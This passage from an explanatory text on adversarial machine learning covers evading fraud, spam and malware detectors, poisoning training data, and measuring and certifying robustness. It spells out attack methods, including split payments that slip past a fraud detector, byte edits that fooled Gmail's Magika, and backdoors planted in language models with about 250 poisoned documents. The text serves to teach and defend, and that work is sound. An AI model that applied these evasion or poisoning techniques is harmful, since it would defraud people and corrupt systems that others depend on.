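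Suppose the bank has noticed the one-euro trick and now counts a payee as new for a full day after the first payment. A single payment of 8,000 euros to a new payee can no longer get through, because it scores 0.2 even with no earlier payments that day. If the thief had to make exactly that payment, no valid variant would evade the detector, which is the situation *Phantomware* describes. But the thief doesn't mind how many payments it takes to get the money.

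| Amount (euros) | n | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7,400 | 0 | 2.96 + 0 + 2 − 5 = −0.04 |
| 6,200 | 1 | 2.48 + 0.5 + 2 − 5 = −0.02 |
| 4,900 | 2 | 1.96 + 1 + 2 − 5 = −0.04 |

All three payments pass, and they total 18,500 euros. The bank would flag a single payment of 8,000 euros with n = 2, which scores 1.2. The thief can steal more than twice that amount because the detector scores each payment separately and never checks the total, which is what matters to the thief. Measuring only how far the single payment is from the threshold would wrongly suggest that the thief must give up 3,000 euros.

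The detector still limits the loss. A fourth payment must stay below 3,750 euros, a fifth below 2,500 and a sixth below 1,250, and the bank flags a seventh whatever its size, so the day's total stays below 26,250 euros. If the bank added a feature for the total sent to new payees that day, it could catch the split much earlier. The thief would then have to spread the theft over several days or several victims, which would give people more time to notice.

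### Learning from the answers

The thief had to know the limits to plan those amounts, and the first section showed how to find them with about thirty test payments. Lowd and Meek proved that this kind of search works for any classifier that adds up weighted quantities. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the classifier passes it. The attacker then measures the relative weight of each feature by repeated halving, as the thief did. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants.

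Halving does not work for yes-or-no features, since a word is either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-hard. But a spammer can evade the filter without knowing which words can change its answer. The spammer starts from a legitimate message that passes and treats every difference from the ideal spam message as a change. The spammer then undoes changes one by one and tries replacing two changes with one, keeping each step if the message still passes. When no further step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

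To test this, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes spam filter and a maximum entropy filter, which fits its word weights differently. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could send test messages to an account behind the filter, but otherwise had only a list of English words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination.

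| Words the spammer could try | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a feature that changed the classifier's answer, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. In the remaining runs, over half of the messages needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. Using only common words cut queries to about a tenth and added only a few changes to the message. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the approach to classifiers for which one of the two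 classes fills a region without dents or holes. Its method does not need to reconstruct the boundary.

Someone with a stolen card can't make ten thousand test payments, though a spammer with a free account can send that many test messages. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and people who know the field need far fewer queries. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the top four to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of an attack's effort, because an attack that uses few queries may take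 a lot of human time.

These attacks depend on seeing how the model responds. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a common pattern in documented cases, in which the attacker first finds a way to query the model without limit. Defenders can make this harder, as Facebook does with its spam detector, another of the cases in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including mass querying. The result combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker may not know which action led to a block, or whether a classifier was involved. A bank can't hide its decisions as easily, because a customer has to know whether a payment went through.

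### Practising on a copy

An attacker who can make only a few queries to the detector can instead test inputs on a surrogate model and use its gradients. This may be a considerable advantage. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) notes that programs that alter malware automatically are typically slower, and may succeed less often, when they have to treat the detector as a black box.

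In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Gmail, which first checks attachments for known signatures and then sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type. Magika, a neural network that Google had released as open source, did part of the sorting but did not itself detect malware. If an attacker makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never reach the PDF scanner and may so evade the whole system.

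The researchers needed no surrogate at first, because Gmail was using Magika's published weights. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Using gradients to choose which bytes to alter, and ignoring whether the file still worked, they fooled Magika on 90% of files by changing five bytes. They then limited themselves to changes that would not break the file, such as edits to comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. Under this restriction, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success in seven common formats, and with no limit on the number of bytes the attack always succeeded. The number of bytes is only a rough measure of difficulty, since altering 100 bytes inside an invisible comment is no more conspicuous than altering ten.

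They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. It helped that they had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also removed its ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending.

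To test how much secrecy would help, Nasr and colleagues next assumed that Gmail used a privately retrained copy. They collected 20 million similar files and trained surrogate models on them. With ten bytes changed, attacks made on a single surrogate of the same design worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they had the exact weights. Attacks made on several surrogates at once succeeded almost as often as direct attacks. Attacks transferred even less well when Gmail's network had a different design from the surrogate. They found standard defences inadequate and developed their own, which Gmail has deployed. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against it.

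Getting the data is probably the harder part for a fraudster. Anyone can gather millions of files, but few outsiders have millions of correctly labeled bank payments.

### What real attackers do

Gradient attacks dominate the research, but there is little evidence that criminals use them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from the commercial phishing detector described in the first section, where the evasive pages used cropping, masking and blurring. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, the vast majority of which were pages unlike anything in its training set rather than adversarial examples.

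Other evidence supports this, though much of it is not independent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim from work by Apruzzese that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) looked at supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It argues that some were the work of academics with no malicious purpose, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. The interviews with practitioners in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) did, however, find evidence of real attacks, in the form of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems.

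The phishing sample is limited as evidence about whether attackers use gradients, because it contains pages that the detector was unsure about, and a good gradient attack makes a classifier confidently wrong. In one version of their Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues pushed the scores of malware well into the range of ordinary harmless apps. A phishing page altered in that way would never have reached the experts who reviewed uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides when asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could detect such attacks.

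Their economic explanation for the lack of gradient attacks is convincing: criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and blurring a logo costs almost nothing. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that the expensive part of a gradient attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common mark for defenders to recognise, rather than the optimisation itself. If he is right, the cost could fall quickly once somebody builds such a tool and sells or publishes it. Pierazzi and colleagues warned of this as "adversarial-malware as a service". Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option, but offer Magika as an exception, because its public weights made changing a few bytes easier than disguising malware by hand.

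The lack of gradient attacks does not make a classifier safer. It may only mean that nobody has needed them yet. A detector that criminals can evade by cropping an image is weak against unskilled attackers, and skilled ones can use the same trick. But the lack of gradient attacks does affect what a defender should fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A bank that lets three split payments through should fix that before it works on gradient attacks. Once it has, the easiest remaining attack will be harder, and may well be one that needs test payments or a surrogate model.

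## Poisoning of the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker influences the data that a classifier learns from, so that ordinary training produces weights that suit the attacker. The thief in the payment examples did not change the detector's weights, and instead looked for payments that would pass.

Formally, poisoning is one optimisation problem wrapped around another. Let D be the clean training data and P the examples that the attacker adds. The attacker's problem is to

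maximise A(θ*) over the permitted choices of P,

where θ* minimises Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D and P together

In the first line, A measures how well the trained classifier serves the attacker. The second line is ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ*. The attacker can't set θ* directly and has to predict which θ* each possible P would produce. In principle this means retraining the classifier for every candidate P, so practical attacks rely on shortcuts.

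### Goals and labels

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on training data mainly by what A rewards.

| Attack | What the attacker wants after training | Do ordinary tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Errors on inputs of every kind | Usually, because overall accuracy drops |
| Targeted | Errors on a few chosen inputs, or on one subgroup | Rarely |
| Backdoor | Errors on any input that carries a chosen trigger | Only if the test data contain the trigger |

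Poisoning is easier when the attacker also controls the labels. Such an attacker can make a scanner accept a particular piece of ransomware by inserting a few copies labelled "harmless" into the training data. Research on targeted attacks therefore concentrates on the harder clean-label case, in which the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. This is often the case in malware detection, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or some other outside method determines the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors for which the attacker can choose the labels.

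### Correct labels that ruin a spam filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how much damage correctly labelled training examples can do. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organisation retrained it about once a week on all incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email entered the training set correctly labelled as spam.

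SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) count those that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 emails of each kind, and "meeting" occurs in 50 legitimate ones and 5 spam ones. The word's score is 5 / (5 + 50), or 0.09. The attacker sends 101 emails that contain the word. After retraining, its score is about 0.68, and a legitimate email about a meeting looks more like spam.

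The best attack email contains every word that the victim's mail might use, because adding a word raises that word's spam score without lowering the scores of the others. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with a dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails made from the Usenet list in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Few people would keep using such a filter, and once they turn it off, the spammer's advertisements get through.

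The attack emails made up 1% of the messages but a far larger share of the text. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. Limiting how much of each email the filter learns from might therefore have weakened the attack considerably.

A second attack aimed to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker filled the attack emails with words that the bid was likely to contain, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target emails, using an inbox of 5,000 emails. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Other mail was largely unaffected, so this attack is harder to notice.

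### One bad point in a hundred

SpamBayes scores each word separately, which makes the effect of an attack email easy to predict. Many classifiers fit all their parameters together, and there the attacker has to work harder. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Their attacker adds a single example x_c with a fixed label and tries to

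maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)) over x_c

The sum runs over a separate validation set, and f is the classifier that results from training with x_c included. Each term is zero for a point that f places well on the correct side, and grows as the point moves towards the wrong side. The attack has four steps:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Retrain the classifier with this example included.
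3. Calculate how the validation loss would change if the example moved slightly in each direction.
4. Move the example a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and return to step 2 until the gain is negligible.

Step 3 would be very slow if it required training a new classifier for each direction. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by using the conditions that an optimal boundary must satisfy. As long as the same training points determine the boundary, it shifts smoothly when one point moves, and the conditions give the rate of the shift.

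They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random image did much less harm. The optimised 7 had a straighter foot and looked more like a 1, so it shifted the decision boundary more than an ordinary mislabelled 7 did.

The test favoured the attacker, who chose the label and knew the rest of a training set of only 100 images. Biggio and colleagues call the assumption of knowing the training data generally unrealistic, but suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead, as an evader uses a surrogate model. They also had to limit how far the poisoned point could move, because with a straight boundary the damage kept growing with distance. A defender who discards extreme points imposes a similar limit.

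### Poisoning by small steps

Attackers can also poison a detector gradually. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector of unusual traffic on Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which traffic varies most. It treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation falls outside them. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can send irregular bursts of useless traffic along the same route the week before, so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

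Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. Adding enough traffic for a week to raise the average volume on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase brought it to 24%. A slower attack increased the volume by only 5% each week, and after three weeks the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. The detector discards traffic that it flags before it retrains, but once it has trained on one week's poison, the next week's is only slightly unusual. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this kind of poisoning, which makes a detector miss attacks, with the kind that disrupts ordinary users, as the dictionary emails did.

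A simpler detector shows how far small steps can go. It flags any point further than r from the average, c, of the last n points. When a new point x replaces an old point xᵢ, the average moves to

c′ = c + (x − xᵢ) / n

as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) explains in its account of work by Kloft and colleagues. Take n = 100 and r = 1, with all the normal points near 0 on a line. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point at 2, and sends a series of points that each lie just inside the limit, at c + 1. The first moves the average by 0.01. Later ones move it further, because each lies further out than the one before. After 70 points the average has passed 1, and the detector accepts the point at 2.

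This calculation assumes that all new points come from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a share q, and genuine points keep arriving near 0, the average stops moving when c = q(c + 1), which gives c = q / (1 − q). With a tenth of the traffic, the attacker can move the average by at most about 0.11. To get the point at 2 accepted, the attacker needs more than half of the traffic. A slower attack is harder to notice, but in this detector it doesn't raise these limits on how far the average can move.

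### What counts as poisoning

Every point in that attack was within the detector's limit and none was mislabelled. It was still poisoning, because the attacker chose the points for their effect on training. The same sequence could occur without an attacker. In factories, sensor readings drift during normal operation, so operators often retrain their detectors on recent data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this retraining by feeding in false readings, so that the detector later accepts a real attack.

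Poisoning does not include data that are unrepresentative by mistake. A spam filter trained only on a law firm's email might block much of a hospital's email and could do as much harm as a dictionary attack, but nobody selected the law firm's email to cause that harm. The distinction matters in practice because adding hospital email should correct the mistake, whereas a poisoner can respond to a fix.

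Evasion can affect training too. If a spammer disguises a message to get it delivered, and the filter later learns from that message, the next version of the filter will be different. Under the definition, this is still evasion rather than poisoning, unless the spammer chose the words to influence the next version.

Because the definition of poisoning depends on purpose, inspecting the data can't always show whether it was poisoned. Suppose a classifier labels any animal on grass as a cow. The fault is the same whether photographers happened to photograph most cows in meadows or an attacker planted the pictures. Vassilev and colleagues report more generally that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

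### Backdoors and the size of the training set

Tianyu Gu and colleagues published the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, and pieces of harmless code for Android malware detectors. (The owner of a model can also plant a backdoor in it for protection.)

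Until recently, researchers usually measured an attack on a language model as a percentage of its training data, which suggested that huge models would be nearly impossible to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest of them received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model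 produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

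The pattern might arise partly because larger models learn more from each example. Model size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the model fixed. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

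The formula for SpamBayes, though far simpler than a language model, suggests another reason. With ten times as much clean mail, 101 attack emails raise the score of "meeting" only from 0.09 to 0.23, because many more legitimate uses of the word count against them. A made-up trigger word has no legitimate uses, so its raw score is 1 once it appears in a single attack email. SpamBayes then moves the score of a rare word towards a neutral value, by an amount that depends only on how many training emails contain the word. Ten attack emails would have the same effect on the trigger's score whether the training set held ten thousand emails or ten million. If language models behave similarly, clean data dilute an attack on common inputs but hardly affect a backdoor, because almost nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

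These results do not yet demonstrate an attack on a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Even so, their results undermine the idea that a large training set protects a model just because the attacker's share of it is small.

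### Attacks outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The cases they document all involve systems that kept learning while in use, which gives outsiders some of that control. Fraud detectors that learn from their own decisions have the same weakness. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that the danger is greatest when a system retrains with few or no checked labels.

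The clearest case is the spam filter in Google's Gmail. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Vassilev and colleagues instead date the attacks to around 2016 and say that the attackers sent millions of emails. Bursztein helped defend the filter, so his account is probably more reliable. He also describes a stronger attacker, since false reports directly affect labels and sending emails does not. Neither Bursztein nor Vassilev and colleagues say how much the filter's accuracy suffered.

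In another case, somebody used a popular virus-sharing platform to submit many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which caused the family to be misclassified. Vassilev and colleagues also include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had changed its behavior. Tay fits the definition only to the extent that those users meant to change it. Bursztein's example of 4chan users who gave the CNN app thousands of one-star ratings fits less well. Their purpose was clear, but they were distorting a ranking, not necessarily the training of a classifier.

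### Defences and their assumptions

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without each new email and discards the email if it causes too many additional errors on a validation set. It caught every dictionary email in their test and rejected no ordinary spam. Averaged over the trials, every dictionary email turned at least 6.8 correct decisions on legitimate mail into errors, while no ordinary spam message turned more than 4.4. The test was small, with 20 training and 50 validation messages in each trial. The method works only if the damage shows up on mail the defender already has, so it failed against the attack on a competitor's bid, which harmed only an email that had not yet arrived.

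Other filters look for examples that are unlike the rest or form their own cluster. They work best when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and an attacker can defeat them by using fewer poisoned examples or making those examples more ordinary. Vassilev and colleagues report that two such methods, developed for images, failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Some defenders instead examine the trained model and try to reconstruct the trigger. These methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so they can miss a trigger that changes with the input.

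Robust statistics limit the influence of poisoned data that gets into the training set. Five traffic readings of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the mean jumps to 29.2 but the median stays at 12. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied this idea to the network detector by replacing variance with a measure of spread based on medians. Poisoning that badly distorted the original detector had little effect on the new one. But a median protects only while most of the readings are genuine. An attacker who controls three of the five can set the median to any value. An attacker who controls one or two can still shift it within the range of the genuine readings, which may be enough for an attack that needs only a small change.

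Provenance checks record where data came from and whether anyone has altered them since. They can stop an intruder from changing stored labels, but not someone who supplies poisoned data through the normal route, as the Gmail spammers did, because the records will correctly show that the reports came from registered users. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to training. This assumes that attackers can't easily obtain more accounts or addresses, but he also describes a busy black market in both.

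He recommends two further checks before a new classifier goes into service: comparing its decisions with those of the previous version on the same traffic, and requiring correct answers on a fixed, curated set of attacks and normal content. Gradual poisoning may pass the comparison if each version differs little from the one before. The fixed set can reveal accumulated drift because it doesn't change with the classifier, but a backdoor will pass unless the set happens to contain the trigger.

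Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee up to a stated number of poisoned examples. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. If a fixed rule assigns each example to a part, regardless of the other examples, one poisoned example can change only one model and therefore one vote. Suppose 101 models vote on an email, and 80 classify it as spam. Twenty-nine poisoned examples could at worst reduce the majority to 51 votes against 50, but thirty could reverse the decision.

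The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker can add more examples than it covers, and raising that number means splitting the training data among more models. Withstanding 250 poisoned examples requires the winning class to lead by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each model then learns from about 0.2% of the data, so a bank with 1,000 confirmed frauds would have about two for each model.

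## Robustness and how it is measured

A voting defence against poisoning can promise that 29 added examples won't change a decision. A claim that a classifier withstands evasion has a similar form, but it limits how far the attacker may alter each input. The quantity behind such a claim is the robust risk:

robust risk = E[max over permitted δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

E is the average over inputs x with true labels y. For each input, the attacker picks the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest, so the robust risk is the average of these worst-case losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the robust risk equals the share of inputs that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong. Robust accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to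 leave an input unchanged.

Both figures depend on the threat model. Suppose thieves send 6,000, 8,000, 9,000, 11,000 and 14,000 euros from five different accounts. Each payment goes to a new payee and is the account's only payment that day. The hypothetical detector flags such payments if they are 7,500 euros or more.

| What each thief may do | Thefts still flagged | Robust accuracy on thefts |
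|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Cut the amount by up to 1,000 euros | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Cut it by up to 2,000 euros | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Cut it by up to 2,000 euros and send the payee one euro first | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Cut it by any amount | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0% when an attacker can change the input without limit. They ask defenders to make claims that others can test, such as 90% accuracy within ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. This is reasonable because attackers can easily get more computing time. But a fraud detector's defenders can reasonably assume a limit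 on test payments, because a bank can enforce it.

Robust accuracy also differs from accuracy under natural change. Suppose the five amounts drift by chance, each by up to 2,000 euros in either direction. On average the detector still catches 72.5% of the thefts, because some amounts rise and most of those that fall stay above the limit. When the thieves choose the changes within the same range, it catches 40%. Accuracy under natural change is an average over whatever inputs occur, whereas an attacker looks for the worst version of each input. A detector that coped well with December's unusual spending may therefore still be easy to evade. A detector that is hard to evade may also cope badly with seasonal change, since a season can shift payments by more than the perturbation budget allows.

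### Measured scores and guarantees

If a model is a single weighted sum, the worst permitted change to an input can be calculated exactly. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so testers run an attack and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. These include inputs that no permitted change would cause it to misclassify, and inputs for which such a change exists but the attack didn't find it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. For example, the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network fell from 56.1% to 45.8% when the attack used more steps.

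Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 out of 100 images, with 20 of those images in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the classifier on 60 images, so the true figure is at most 40%. AutoAttack, a standard test introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four attacks with fixed settings in this way. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports its results on 49 defences that involved no randomness. For all but one of them, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases and thirty in eight.

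A certified score is a lower bound because it counts only the inputs for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters the classifier's correct answer. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, dividing a payment's score by the weight on its amount gives such a proof. It shows that no cut of less than 3,000 euros can get the 8,000-euro payment through. The guarantee covers only cuts to the amount, so the one-euro trick still defeats the detector.

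True robust accuracy lies between the certified score and the accuracy measured under attack. Most defences have no certificate. In that case, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the most anyone can say is that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example.

### Certifying with noise

Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. It works as follows:

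1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the class that comes up most often.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower estimate of p, the probability that the original classifier assigns a noisy copy to that class.

If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every input within a straight-line distance of

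R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64.

The 1.28 comes from the worst case for the defender. The classifier mislabels a tenth of the noisy copies, and the attacker does best if all of these lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For exactly a tenth of the noise to cross that boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64. Moving the input by less than that leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the correct side, so the majority doesn't change. Any other arrangement of errors helps the attacker less, so the proof needs no assumptions about the original classifier.

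Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding noise during training gave little protection. Smoothing adds noise during both training and use, takes a vote among the resulting predictions, and uses far more noise than the attack it guards against. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, where random guessing would score 0.1%:

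| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The radii are also small. An attacker who changes every value in such an image by 8/255, a common limit in tests, moves the image a distance of 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table. The guarantee applies to straight-line distance, and Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can extend it in any direction without knowing more about the classifier.

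In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on p, the probability that a noisy copy of the input receives the predicted class. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so defenders estimate it by sampling. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample received the same class, a defender who wanted 99.9% confidence could claim only that p is at least 0.993. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23.

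### Hidden gradients

A defence can raise its measured robustness without removing any errors, by disabling the attack used to measure it. Suppose the bank rounded every amount down to a whole thousand euros before scoring it. A tiny change to almost any amount would leave the score the same, so the gradient would be zero and a gradient attack would have no information about how to change the amount. The thief could still get the 8,000-euro payment through by cutting it to 4,999.

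Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can hide useful gradients. Steps such as rounding make the gradients zero, undefined or wrong. Randomness makes them vary between runs. Very long chains of computation make them vanish or become extremely large.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers accepted Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are too linear, and intended the encoding to break that linearity. With ten levels, values of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.69 all become 1111110000, because each exceeds the first six levels. Ordinary gradient descent can't work on such rows, so the designers built a special attack for them. Under this attack, at ε = 0.031, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with the encoding and adversarial training.

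The designers' own results should have raised doubts, because adversarial examples made on a different model without the encoding reduced the 80% to 67%. An attacker who knew less had done better than one who knew everything, which suggests that the better-informed attacker's method was faulty.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defence. They ran each image forwards through the real encoding, but on the backward pass they replaced every jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp. The ramp shows which way to move a pixel, and over many steps that was enough, even though it isn't the true gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% with the encoding alone, no better than an undefended network, and to 30% with both the encoding and adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the adversarially trained network weaker, because training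 had prepared it only for the designers' less effective attack.

### Broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined this defence and eight others, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two were adversarial training and a closely related method. The nine were nearly all the defences of that kind at the conference, so the choice of weak targets can't explain the result.

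Athalye and colleagues concluded that defenders need to try adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. They also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget still fail on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
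- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

The checklist for detecting hidden gradients came with a warning that it might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence does not hide its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised this practice. Defences that inject random noise can hide gradients without showing all the signs on the checklist.

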